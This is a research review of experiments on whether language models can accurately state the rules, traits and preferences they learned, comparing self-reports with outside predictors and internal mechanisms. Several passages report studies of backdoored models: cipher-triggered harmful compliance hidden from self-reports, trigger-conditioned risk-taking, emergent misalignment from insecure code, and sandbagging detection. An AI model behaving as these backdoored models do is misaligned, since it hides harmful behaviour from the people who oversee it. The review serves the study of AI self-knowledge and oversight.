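| | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% |

About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people. The human figure is a little too low because 18.8% of people's rules were missing or too unclear to classify, and it rises to about 9% without them. People also saw the puzzles as pictures, while the models in this comparison received grids of digits, one for each colour.

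Some of the unintended rules used those digits. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by the digit for their colour, and remove the first two. Gemini's rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong grid for the test.

In another puzzle, the solver had to find the shape at the bottom of a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude instead looked for the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. That rule fitted the examples and would have worked on every test grid, so no one could have detected the different rule from the outputs alone.

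Unintended rules were less reliable on new grids. o3's grid was correct for 96% of the roughly 275 intended rules it gave, but for only 55% of the roughly 137 unintended rules that fitted the examples. These figures are calculated from the published percentages. Some of the difference may arise because harder puzzles lead to both unintended rules and wrong grids.

The stated rule matched the accompanying grid in 98.1% of o3's answers, 94.5% of Gemini's and 92.4% of Claude's, though the rule came first and may have influenced the grid. Accurate reports of unexpected rules were common in this study, whereas Sherburn and colleagues found none in the answers they reviewed.

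A model's rule can change from one attempt to the next. The researchers ran each model three times on 48 puzzles. Among the puzzles they could compare, a model's rules fell into the same category all three times for only 54% to 56%. Some of this variation may come from the grading, since two graders agreed on about 85% of the rules. Still, a single answer is weak evidence that a model always solves a puzzle in a particular way.

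The models also sometimes found a rule but could not apply it. When o3 received the puzzles as pictures, it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of them but produced only 29.2% of the grids correctly. Many of the errors came from misreading the picture.

In a small follow-up, the researchers replaced the digits with symbols such as "?" and "&", which leaves the puzzles unchanged. Averaged over two runs, GPT-5.2's score fell from 79% to 65% on the original ARC puzzles and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. They suspect that training on ARC puzzles has made models depend on the digits. Alternatively, grids of punctuation marks may be harder for a model to read.

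### Acting well without the rule

In the text games of *HERO'S JOURNEY*, a player can do fairly well without finding the rule, because the efficiency score gives some credit for trial and error. With five possible weapons, a player who tries them in random order scores 0.32 on average.

Copying can raise the score further. Suppose the accounts of earlier adventures mention only two weapons, and one of them is right for the new guardian. A player who picks between them at random has a 50% chance of succeeding on the first try. If further accounts bring the number of weapons to six, the chance drops to about 17%, even though the player now has more evidence about the rule. This explains how the models could do worse on one task as the accounts became more informative.

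Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026), who designed the games, found a correlation of 0.54 between stating the rule and playing efficiently across both kinds of task. The correlation was 0.72 when the models had to choose a weapon, but only 0.36 when they had to work out the steps, and this weaker correlation could be due to chance.

People who missed the rule generally played inefficiently, and the models played better than people with similarly low scores for stating the rule. On average, people scored 0.13 higher than the strongest model for play and 0.30 higher for stating the rule, on scales from 0 to 1. These margins are rough because the study included only seven people, but they suggest that efficient play is better evidence of knowing the rule in people than in models.

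### What a wrong stated rule can mean

If a model labels well but states the wrong rule, it may have learned the right rule but failed to put it into words. It may instead have used an unintended rule and reported it accurately, as o3 often did. Or there may have been no short rule to report, in which case the failure shows little about the model's insight into itself. The lack of a short rule might explain both the overlong rules in the study by Liu and colleagues and GPT-4's long "or" rules for "wudsy".

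An experimenter can narrow down the possibilities with test inputs for which the intended rule and the closest example give different labels. In the number task, the intended rule labels 35 False because its tens digit is odd, but the closest example, 27, is True. If the model gives most of these inputs the same labels as their closest examples, it isn't using the intended rule. A rule based on an unintended cue could produce the same labels by coincidence, so the test should also include inputs for which the likely cues and the closest example give different labels.

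The stated rule should then be compared with other descriptions of the same labels, such as the nearest-neighbour method. If the rule predicts the model's labels on new inputs better than that method does, it is a useful description even if it isn't the intended rule. If the nearest-neighbour method does better, the model probably used something other than its stated rule.

The wording of the request matters too. Sherburn and colleagues told the models that the pattern was very simple, which was true of the rule behind the examples but may not have been true of how the models labelled. A more neutral request would ask how the model decides on a label and let it answer that it compares the input with the examples or has no definite rule. Such an answer could still be false, so it needs the same checks as a stated rule.

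## Asking for a rule learned in training

An experimenter can fine-tune a model on the labelled examples, then ask for the rule in a prompt that contains none of them, so that the model cannot infer the rule from its prompt.

The model can still guess the rule. If a question mentions a list of numbers to put in order, "smallest first" is a good guess even for someone who has never seen the task. These experiments therefore need an estimate of how often the model would name the right rule without having learned it.

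### Functions, cities and coins

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict the outputs of 19 arithmetic functions, such as *x* + 14. Each function had a meaningless name of six random letters, and the inputs were whole numbers from −99 to 98. For eight of the functions, some training examples also combined functions or added numbers to them. No training example contained a definition. After training, the model could define most of the simple functions in Python when asked what they computed, but it had more trouble with functions that multiply and then add. In a separate run, it did well even with large constants, as in *x* + 883.

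To measure guessing, the researchers swapped the function names and compared how often the model gave the definition "*x* + 14" for the function that adds 14 with how often it gave it for the others. A model that favoured "*x* + 14" regardless of the name would give it as often for the other functions as for the one that adds 14.

In another task, the training examples gave distances and directions between a place called, for instance, "City 50337" and known cities at least 2,000 km away. When asked which city this was, GPT-3.5 answered correctly 56% of the time, averaged over five cities. A third task was to predict the flips of a biased coin. The models weren't very accurate at stating the bias, but those trained on a coin with an 80% chance of heads gave the answer "0.8" a higher probability than those trained on a 70% coin. From these probabilities alone, the researchers could tell which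 coin a model had seen for 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all eight of GPT-4.

The weakest results came from a task in which the functions had no names. Each model saw short runs of inputs and outputs from two functions, but wasn't told that there were two. It learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly, but on a multiple-choice question it picked the right pair of functions only somewhat more often than chance. A name may give the model something to associate with the rule. Most labelling tasks, including the lizard strings, have no name for the rule, so this result may be the best guide to them.

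A model might also work out the rule only when asked, using training examples it recalls. Treutlein and colleagues think this unlikely, because GPT-3.5 did worse with up to 200 of the examples in its prompt than after fine-tuning, and it couldn't reason in writing in either case. The comparison is uneven because fine-tuning used thousands of examples. But going from 10 examples in the prompt to 200 hardly helped, which suggests that the number of examples wasn't the main obstacle.

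### Reporting a trait

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models on choices that showed a tendency, such as always favouring the riskier option, without naming it. They then asked the models about their own tendencies. According to *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), the models could describe themselves as risk-seeking with significant accuracy.

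*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated three of these experiments on open models. After training on risky choices, Gemma-2-9B described itself correctly in every answer. Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, trained to write insecure code, did so in 82% of its answers. Gemma-2-27B learned a game in which it had to get the other player to say a secret word, and its answers fitted the word 72% of the time for "ring" and 68% for "spring". Many of the questions, such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", named the possible answers, so a model could answer them correctly without being able to describe its tendency unprompted.

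A more demanding test is whether the report changes when the behaviour changes back. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code. Either can make a model behave harmfully in general. They then fine-tuned the same models on correct answers or secure code. These are the average scores from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful):

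| | Measured harmfulness | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia, after wrong answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Trivia, after correct answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Code, after insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Code, after secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Before any fine-tuning, measured harmfulness was 0.07 and the self-ratings were close to zero. Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between measured harmfulness and self-ratings was 0.79. The trivia models are less convincing evidence than the code models, because a model trained to give wrong answers might call itself harmful simply as another wrong answer. That doesn't explain why the code models' ratings also rose and fell. After the second round of training, the trivia models rated themselves much less harmful than they were, so anyone relying on these ratings would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

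### Reporting weights

A single word such as "risky" is a very short rule. Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models could report something more detailed. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices made on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for instance, always chose between two condos that differed in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and 100. If *oᵢ* is an option's value on attribute *i*, rescaled to a common range, then

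score(*o*) = *w*₁*o*₁ + *w*₂*o*₂ + … + *w*₅*o*₅,

and the character picks the option with the higher score. Suppose Macbeth's weight is 80 for natural light and −40 for ceiling height, and two condos differ in nothing else. One with values of 0.9 and 0.5 scores 72 − 20 = 52, and one with values of 0.5 and 0.1 scores 40 − 4 = 36, so Macbeth picks the first. The weights themselves never appeared in training.

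The researchers then had each model make new choices, and estimated from these the weights it was really using. They matched the intended weights closely, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87. In separate prompts, the models reported how heavily they would weigh each attribute. The table shows the correlation between the reported weights and the ones the choices revealed:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
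|---|---|---|
| Reports from the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row measures guessing. Because the weights were random, knowing what people usually want in a condo barely helped. For the last row, the researchers trained the models to report the weights of 50 characters and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the two halves.

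As a rough calculation, if the weights average about zero and the differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction, two sets of weights with correlation *r* favour the same option in a share 1 − arccos(*r*)/180° of choices. This is 68% for *r* = 0.54 and 77% for *r* = 0.75, compared with 50% for guessing. So the models' reports were informative about their choices, but predicting each choice from them would still often give the wrong answer. People don't necessarily do better, since the highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

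Training on reports also helped with 100 new characters whose preferences the models had to imagine. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is promising, since the training hadn't covered these preferences. But the models could have based both their choices and their reports on common sense about what a character would like, so a high correlation is weaker evidence of self-knowledge here than it is for random weights.

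Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Learning to choose by certain weights may also have taught the models to state those weights. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, say the study has strong controls against models inferring the answer from the prompt, but they repeat its caution that the reports may reflect stored self-knowledge instead of real-time monitoring.

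### Procedures that models could not explain

The experiments in *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, from 2026, went much less well. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b to answer immediately, without written reasoning, on four tasks:

- **Sorting.** The model puts four to eight numbers in increasing order.
- **Table lookup.** One table matches Greek letters with numbers, and another matches numbers with colours. Given two letters, the model must find their numbers, subtract the smaller from the larger and give the colour of the result. If alpha is 9 and beta is 4, it gives the colour for 5. The instructions never mention subtraction, and the tables change every time.
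- **Hot Square Capture.** In this invented game on a four-by-four board, each player has one piece. A piece moves one square at a time, but can capture only from a "hot" square, and the hot squares form a checkerboard pattern.
- **Chess.** The model gives the first move of a puzzle's solution.

The lookup is the most informative of these, because it's hard to see how a model could get the colours right with fresh tables without computing the difference in some form. If a model that gets them right can't mention the subtraction, it has failed to report a step it almost certainly carries out.

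The researchers asked the models to justify each answer and, except in chess, to explain the rules in a separate prompt. Another model, which had the correct rules, judged the replies. Accuracy on all four tasks rose with training, but the models generally couldn't explain what they were doing. According to one reply about the board game, a move depended on whether the square between the two pieces was hot, but the real rule concerns the square a piece captures from.

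Only sorting went fairly well, though a model sometimes stated that it had sorted the numbers alphabetically. A model can also easily justify sorting after the fact, because the sorted list it has just written is in its context.

Letting the models reason in writing while they learned the board game didn't enable them to state its rules correctly. The researchers used reinforcement learning to reward good moves, regardless of the reasoning. Both models learned to play, but their reasoning about the rules was incoherent or illegible. Before training, both had answered that they didn't know the rules. Afterwards, Llama gave false rules and gpt-oss-20b still answered that it didn't know them. One commenter on the post pointed out that there is little reason to expect otherwise, since a model gets no extra reward for writing "I know the rules".

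### Guessing the rule before training

The researchers also tried a version of the lookup task in which the model had to add the two numbers. After training, the model named the right rule a substantial fraction of the time, but the researchers later realised that it had guessed addition at a similar rate before training.

This is the study's most useful control, and it takes little extra work. The evidence of learning is *a* − *b*, where *b* is the share of answers that state the right rule before training and *a* is the share afterwards. Suppose a model names addition in 40 of 100 answers before training and 43 of 100 afterwards. The difference of three answers could easily be chance, but a reader who saw only the 43% might conclude that the model can often state the rule it learned.

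The control can also underestimate guessing. Treutlein and colleagues considered the original model too easy a baseline for most of their tests because it often refused to answer their questions. Training might make a model more willing to guess without teaching it anything about the rule, which would make *a* − *b* misleadingly large.

Comparing two trained models avoids this. The experimenter can train one copy on addition and another on subtraction, then ask both the same question. If the copy trained on subtraction outputs "add" as often as the copy trained on addition, the stated rule doesn't depend on what the model learned. The coin experiment used this design, and the random weights of Plunkett and colleagues serve the same purpose. For sorting, the experimenter could train a second copy to put the largest number first.

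A model can also answer a question about its learned rule correctly just by repeating the behaviour it was trained on. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to certain questions with set words, and restricted its output to the 50 words used. The model could then answer "What will my first word likely be?" without training on that question. But it would also get this right if it began its reply with the word it had learned to use.

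### Why a trait may be easier to report

The commenter who pointed out that writing "I know the rules" earns no extra reward also suggested that a model can learn a rule either as a trait of the assistant character it plays or as a habit of producing certain outputs. On this view, training on risky choices would favour the trait, because risk-takers are a familiar type of person. Turning symbols into numbers and subtracting them isn't characteristic of any familiar type, so the model would learn that rule as a habit and be unable to describe it.

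Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, offer some support for this from a model's internal activity. When they fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B to make risky or safe choices, the training mostly added the same vector (a fixed list of numbers) to that activity, whatever the text. Training such a vector directly worked about as well. For a model trained to choose safely, the words most closely associated with the vector included "cautious" and "lowering". The researchers suggest that the model already has a representation of caution, which it uses for many purposes. Training that strengthens this representation would then change both the model's choices and its description of itself.

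On this account, a model should be worse at reporting a rule that isn't already a single concept. Wang and colleagues also trained Gemma to take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger. It learned this almost perfectly, but did worse than the original model on questions about whether it had such a trigger. Betley and colleagues had earlier got better results on this task.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, found a similar divide in models that an attacker might produce. They fine-tuned nine models to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher, then added a component trained to make models describe themselves. With this component, seven of the nine revealed at least once that they complied with harmful requests, but none mentioned the cipher. The researchers attribute this to the ciphers' names appearing only in the users' messages, which the models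 hadn't learned to write.

The division between traits and procedures isn't clean, though. "Multiply by three and add two" is a procedure, and Wang and colleagues got Gemma to identify it. Macbeth's random preferences in condos don't form a familiar personality type, yet GPT-4o could partly report them. The wording of the request may explain some of this. Plunkett and colleagues named all five attributes and asked only for a number for each, and Treutlein and colleagues asked for the definition of a function, whereas a model asked to explain the table lookup has to mention the subtraction unprompted.

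The same comparison doesn't separate familiarity from simplicity, because sorting is both the simplest of the four tasks and the one most likely to have been in the models' earlier training. Chess is also familiar, but a model can know the rules of chess without being able to explain why it chose a particular move. A fairer test would compare a familiar procedure, such as adding the two numbers, with an invented one that has the same number of steps, such as adding three to the larger number.

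### Small models and narrow training

A commenter objected that the 2026 results came from two quite small models that hadn't been trained to reason, and suspected that reasoning models might do much better. The researchers agreed that testing more models would be good, but replied that gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model, released only half a year earlier. The commenter accepted the correction and said it made the results more surprising.

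Later work supports the part of the objection about size. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with random weights on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All five learned to choose by the weights, with correlations of about 0.9 between the intended weights and those inferred from their choices. Only the largest began to report its weights with any accuracy. The models with four and eight billion parameters tended to report the opposite of what they did, and nobody has explained why. Among the Gemma 4 models tested, only the one with 31 billion parameters became good at reporting its weights.

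A model the size of Llama 3.1 8B may therefore be unable to report even the weights that GPT-4o could partly report, so Llama's failure with the board game doesn't show that procedures are especially hard to put into words. But Gemma-2-9B readily described itself as risk-seeking, so small models can report some of what they learn.

The amount of training also mattered. After 1,000 training steps, a tuned version of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 chose well (0.82), but its reports hardly matched its choices (0.25). After 3,000 steps, its choices were slightly better (0.92) and its reports matched them much more closely (0.83), although it had never been trained to report. An experimenter who stopped training as soon as the choices were good would have concluded that the model couldn't explain them.

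A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and whether it can report what it learned from a given task also depends on which layers are trained. Qwen3-14B reported its weights much better when Atkinson and colleagues trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. Wang and colleagues found that Gemma could answer questions about a learned function when they trained one well-chosen layer, but hardly at all when they trained every layer.

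The fine-tuning in the 2026 experiments was deliberately narrow, and the models did noticeably worse on slight variations of the tasks, such as inserting a new number into an already sorted list. A model that has learned only to produce whole sorted lists may have no general sorting rule to report. Treutlein and colleagues, by contrast, reworded their training examples in many ways and taught 19 functions at once.

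Training can also damage a model's ability to answer questions. After long training on chess, the models tended to reply to any chess question with a move. The researchers had mixed in ordinary instruction-following examples to prevent this, and without them the models completely lost the ability to explain moves. If a model gives a garbled answer or none, that is therefore little evidence about its self-knowledge. It would help to test whether the same model can still explain a different subject, or chess rules it could state before training.

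### Training models to report, and later tests

Training might fix such failures. One suggestion in the discussion of the 2026 post was to use adapters, which are small sets of added weights. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) describes an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model explain what the fine-tuning changed. Shenoy and colleagues trained adapters of this kind on hundreds of models with known behaviours, including 98 that followed a simple rule such as always choosing the cheapest home.

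Without an adapter, Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 14 billion parameters described their trained behaviours less than 10% of the time, and the larger ones did no better. With an adapter, the smallest model described behaviours left out of the adapter's training 37.7% of the time, and the largest did so 77.3% of the time. The low rates without an adapter can't be compared directly with the much higher scores that Bozoukov and colleagues found, because the questions were very different. Shenoy and colleagues asked things like whether the model had any unusual characteristics, without offering "risk or safety" as possible answers.

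The adapters also produced false reports. In one test, 15.8% of responses claimed that a model was deliberately underperforming when it wasn't, compared with 33.0% for two models that were. When a model had learned dozens of behaviours that served one hidden goal, the adapter revealed 16 of 52 but never the goal.

The discussion of the 2026 post also produced an idea for scoring such reports. The trained model writes one set of instructions for the whole task, and an untrained copy follows them on new inputs. Because the instructions must work for every input, the trained model can't pass on the answer to a particular question. If the untrained copy does well on the table lookup only when the instructions mention subtraction, its score shows whether the trained model supplied the missing step.

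Tests on stronger models have so far covered general behaviour rather than rules taught through examples. Blandfort and Pawar (*Strangers to Themselves*, 2026) asked 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, to predict how often they would do things like abandon a correct answer when a user objected. When the models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions were almost unrelated to their behaviour (a correlation of 0.04). On the four sets of tests that allowed a comparison, the leading models didn't predict their behaviour significantly better than the smaller ones, though the uncertainty was too large to rule out a modest advantage.

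Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the kind of behaviour in the records, but the training also changed that behaviour, so their answers partly described the models as they were before fine-tuning. Training a model to state its rule could likewise change how it labels examples, so researchers need to measure its labels again afterwards.

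Nobody seems to have repeated the table lookup or the board game on a leading model from late 2026. Atkinson and colleagues found that letting the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 reason before reporting its weights kept the reports fairly accurate throughout training, without the early collapse. The result comes from a single training run, but it fits the commenter's suspicion that reasoning helps. Letting the model reason also raises a new difficulty, because a model that reasons at length could imagine a few choices, see which options it prefers and infer its weights from those preferences, much as an outside observer would.

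## Testing whether a stated rule is a report on the model itself

When the labelled examples are in the prompt, a model can infer the rule from them as any reader would, without using any information about itself. The rule it states may then predict the model's own labels perfectly, but the model would have stated the same rule even if it had labelled differently.

The experimenter can avoid this problem by training the model on the examples and then asking for the rule without including them in the prompt, provided they also check what the model would have guessed before training. If the examples are in the prompt, the experimenter can compare the model's answer with an outsider's. A stronger but harder test is to alter the model's internal activity and see how this affects the answer.

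### What an outsider could work out

A model has privileged access if it can use information about itself that an outside observer can't get. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, describes the hypothesis that models have this access and can use it to explain themselves. If this is true, a model should explain its own labels better than an outsider can.

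How much the comparison proves depends on what the outsider sees. Suppose the examples fit the rule "contains the word lizard", but the model answers False whenever a string contains a digit. None of the examples has a digit, so an outsider who sees only the examples will state the lizard rule. If the model mentions digits, it has used something beyond the examples. An outsider who also sees the model's labels for several hundred new strings can find the exception too. If the model does no better than this outsider, it may still have insight into itself, but the experiment doesn't show that.

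Examples that fit two rules are useful for testing whether a stated rule is a report on the model itself. Si and colleagues used prompts in which the label could depend on whether a review was positive or on whether it was about a film. Suppose a model follows sentiment in 70% of such prompts and subject in the other 30%. An outsider who always answers "sentiment" will be right 70% of the time. If the model's stated rule matches its labels in 90% of prompts, the examples alone can't explain the match.

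Even that result could have another explanation. If a model is more sensitive to sentiment in a particular prompt, it may label by sentiment and, in a separate prompt, also infer a rule about sentiment. The same preference would then affect both answers, even if the model did not use its labels to infer the rule.

### Explanations from the same model and from others

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* compares models' explanations of themselves with explanations from other models. Mayne, Kang and colleagues had 18 models make yes-or-no judgements about cases from seven real datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. A second model then predicted the first model's answers to similar cases, which differed from the explained case in at most two features. The explanations removed between 11.0% and 36.5% of the second model's prediction errors, depending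 on the model being explained.

The researchers then replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the share of errors each kind of explanation removed, averaged over three models per family:

| Family | Model's own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
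| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The model's own explanation was more useful than the other model's in every family, and the differences were statistically significant. But the other model's explanation was still 88% to 95% as useful, so most of the benefit didn't depend on which model wrote it.

The comparison also somewhat favoured the model. The outsider was explaining its own answer, which happened to match the model's, and hadn't seen the model's answers to other cases. An outsider given a few hundred of those answers might have done better than the model. Some of the model's advantage may also come from hidden reasoning that only it could read, although the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason before answering, still had an advantage of 1.7 percentage points. In a summary of the work, Mayne and colleagues add that models may have learned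 facts about themselves during training, which would help them without any introspection when questioned.

Between about 6% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, and explained that it avoids intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. This contradicted its stated principle, which an outsider might well have offered too.

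### Models that predict their own answers

The comparison with an outsider comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether a model can predict its own answers better than another model can. Typically, the model had to predict the second character of its response to a prompt. If it would continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", the right answer was "u". The model had to answer without writing anything first.

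The researchers fine-tuned each model on thousands of facts about its own answers, then fine-tuned a second model on the same kind of facts about the first. On new kinds of prompt, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's answers correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on its own answers, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o's. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More training data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35%.

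In a further experiment, they fine-tuned the self-predicting GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without retraining it to predict itself. This changed its answers to other prompts too. Where its answer had changed, its prediction matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7% of the time. If the predictions had come from memorised facts about its old behaviour, they would have matched the old answers more often than the new ones.

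Binder and colleagues suggest that the model works out its answer internally and then identifies the property it was asked about. This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. It would also mean that a model that can simulate its label for one string doesn't necessarily know what rule its labels follow. To find the rule, it would have to simulate many labels and look for a pattern in them, much as an outsider does with the model's actual labels.

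*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises another objection. A model may predict its own answers better than a differently trained model can because the two models differ, not because it introspects. For example, GPT-4o tends to finish a sentence about a mountain in its own way, which makes it harder for it to predict how Llama would finish the sentence. A fairer comparison would use a predictor with nearly the same tendencies, such as a copy of the model from slightly earlier in training.

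The advantage also disappears on some questions. Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether it would change its answer when asked "Are you sure?", but GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate at predicting this about Llama. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether a particular edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. They trained one version of each model on records of its own behaviour and another on records of the other model's behaviour. In both cases, the outside model did as well as the model predicting itself.

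Blandfort and Pawar gave models a record of their own past behaviour and asked them to predict how they would behave in related tests. The predictions correlated at 0.19 with what the models did. Claude Sonnet 4's predictions from the same records correlated at 0.28. The models also did no better with their own record than with another model's.

By contrast, *Me, Myself, and π* reports that leading models do have privileged access to their own tendencies, though the ability doesn't carry over easily between models or tasks. The findings may differ partly because the studies ask different kinds of questions. A model can compute the first word of its answer internally, but whether it would give in to a persistent user depends on a longer exchange that it can't easily simulate.

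A model's correct report about its own settings can be misleading. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) describe a model that wrote a sentence and correctly inferred its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. They consider this a minimal case of introspection. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) cites later experiments in which such reports matched the style of the text rather than the actual temperature. Another model that read the same text could infer the temperature just as accurately.

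### Explaining a neuron from its labels

The outsider's method also works on parts of a network. A neuron's activation is a number that changes from word to word as the network processes text. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI showed GPT-4 passages of text and the activations of one neuron in GPT-2, a much smaller model. GPT-4 proposed a description of what the neuron responds to, then used only that description to predict the neuron's activations. The researchers scored the description by how well the predictions matched the real values.

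Describing a GPT-2 neuron is the same task as finding a rule from labelled examples, with activations in place of labels. GPT-2 produces the activations but doesn't write the description, so the description isn't a self-report. A high score shows that the description predicts when the neuron is active, but not how the neuron affects the model's answers. Testing that requires changing the neuron's activation and observing the output.

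Later methods apply the same idea to features, which are recurring patterns across many neurons. A small network called a sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into a short list of active features, and a language model then describes each one.

### Copying activity from one run to another

Activation patching tests how part of a model's internal activity affects its answer. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts, copies the internal values at one point in the first run into the same point in the second, and checks whether the second answer changes. If it does, the copied values carry information that affects the answer.

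Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, used patching to study how models carry out a rule such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". Each prompt contained the rule, eight examples and a new number. The difficulty is that a change of answer could mean that the copied values carry the result of the test (whether the number is greater than 5) or just the word "cat". The researchers separated these possibilities with four prompts, for instance with the numbers 8 and 3:

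| Prompt | Rule | Number | Greater than 5? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | dog if greater than 5, otherwise cat | 8 | Yes | dog |
| New number | dog if greater than 5, otherwise cat | 3 | No | cat |
| New rule | cat if greater than 5, otherwise dog | 8 | Yes | cat |
| New number and rule | cat if greater than 5, otherwise dog | 3 | No | dog |

The original prompt and the one with both changes have the same answer, so copying values from the second into the first should not change the answer if those values encode the answer word. If they encode the result of the test, the copied result is "no", and the original rule then gives "cat".

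In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, copying the values at layer 22 had this effect almost every time. From layer 23 onwards, the copied values carried the answer word instead. In 17 of the 18 combinations of three models and six languages, the researchers found a layer that met their criteria for carrying the test result.

Process faithfulness requires this kind of evidence. If one of these models stated that it checks whether the number is greater than 5 and then picks a word, the first half would describe an identifiable step. The second half is less certain, because the researchers found no general step for choosing between two answers. They found an internal direction that switched "dog" and "cat" almost perfectly, but it had practically no effect when the labels were "fox" and "owl".

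However, the prompts stated the rule, so the models didn't have to work it out from the examples, and nobody asked them to state it. The obvious next step is to remove the rule from the prompts, keep the examples, and check whether the same layers still carry the result of the same test.

### Whether examples and instructions lead to the same place

A stated rule would be easier to trust if a model represented a task in the same way whether it learned the task from examples or from a written instruction. Function vectors, which Todd and colleagues introduced, allow a test of this. A function vector is a list of numbers that makes a model perform a task when the experimenter adds it to the model's internal activity. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, describe how to find one:

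1. Run the model on prompts with correct examples, such as countries and their capitals, and record the average output of each attention head. Attention heads are the components that move information between positions in the text.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that they no longer show the task.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its recorded average, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
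4. Repeat this for every head, choose the heads with the largest effects, and add their recorded averages together.

The effect of a head *h* in step 3 is

effect(*h*) = *P*(correct answer, with *h* replaced) − *P*(correct answer, without the replacement).

Davidson and colleagues extended the method to written instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city", using about 50 simple tasks. Adding the vector from an instruction to a prompt with no instruction or examples raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models, so both instructions and examples can yield a useful vector.

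The vectors came mostly from different heads. The 20 most important heads for examples and the 20 for instructions had four in common in Llama-3.1-8B and seven in Llama-3.2-3B. This is still much more overlap than chance, since two random sets of 20 from Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads would share 0.4 heads on average. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either one, though in some models adding the same vector twice worked about as well.

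The two routes therefore seem to overlap only partly. A model that has learned a task from examples may not hold it in the form it would use for a written rule, so the rule it states may not match its labels. But the experiment concerns how models read instructions, and writing them may work differently. The researchers also acknowledge that their method may have missed a shared representation.

### Comparing stated rules with the mechanism

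*Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models* (2025), a preliminary report from Brown University, directly tests the connection between labels and stated rules. It uses the "wudsy" task, in which Loo and colleagues had found that GPT-4's rules nearly always matched its labels. A small Llama 3.1 model labelled an object before stating the rule, so the stated rule couldn't influence the label.

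In the patching experiment, the researchers ran the model a second time with the label words in the examples disturbed, which reversed its answer. They then copied activity between the two runs and looked for places where this changed both the label and the stated rule. For the two rules they tried, "not a circle" and "blue or a circle", some copies changed the label, but none changed the stated rule. They took this as strong evidence that the label and the rule don't come from one internal representation.

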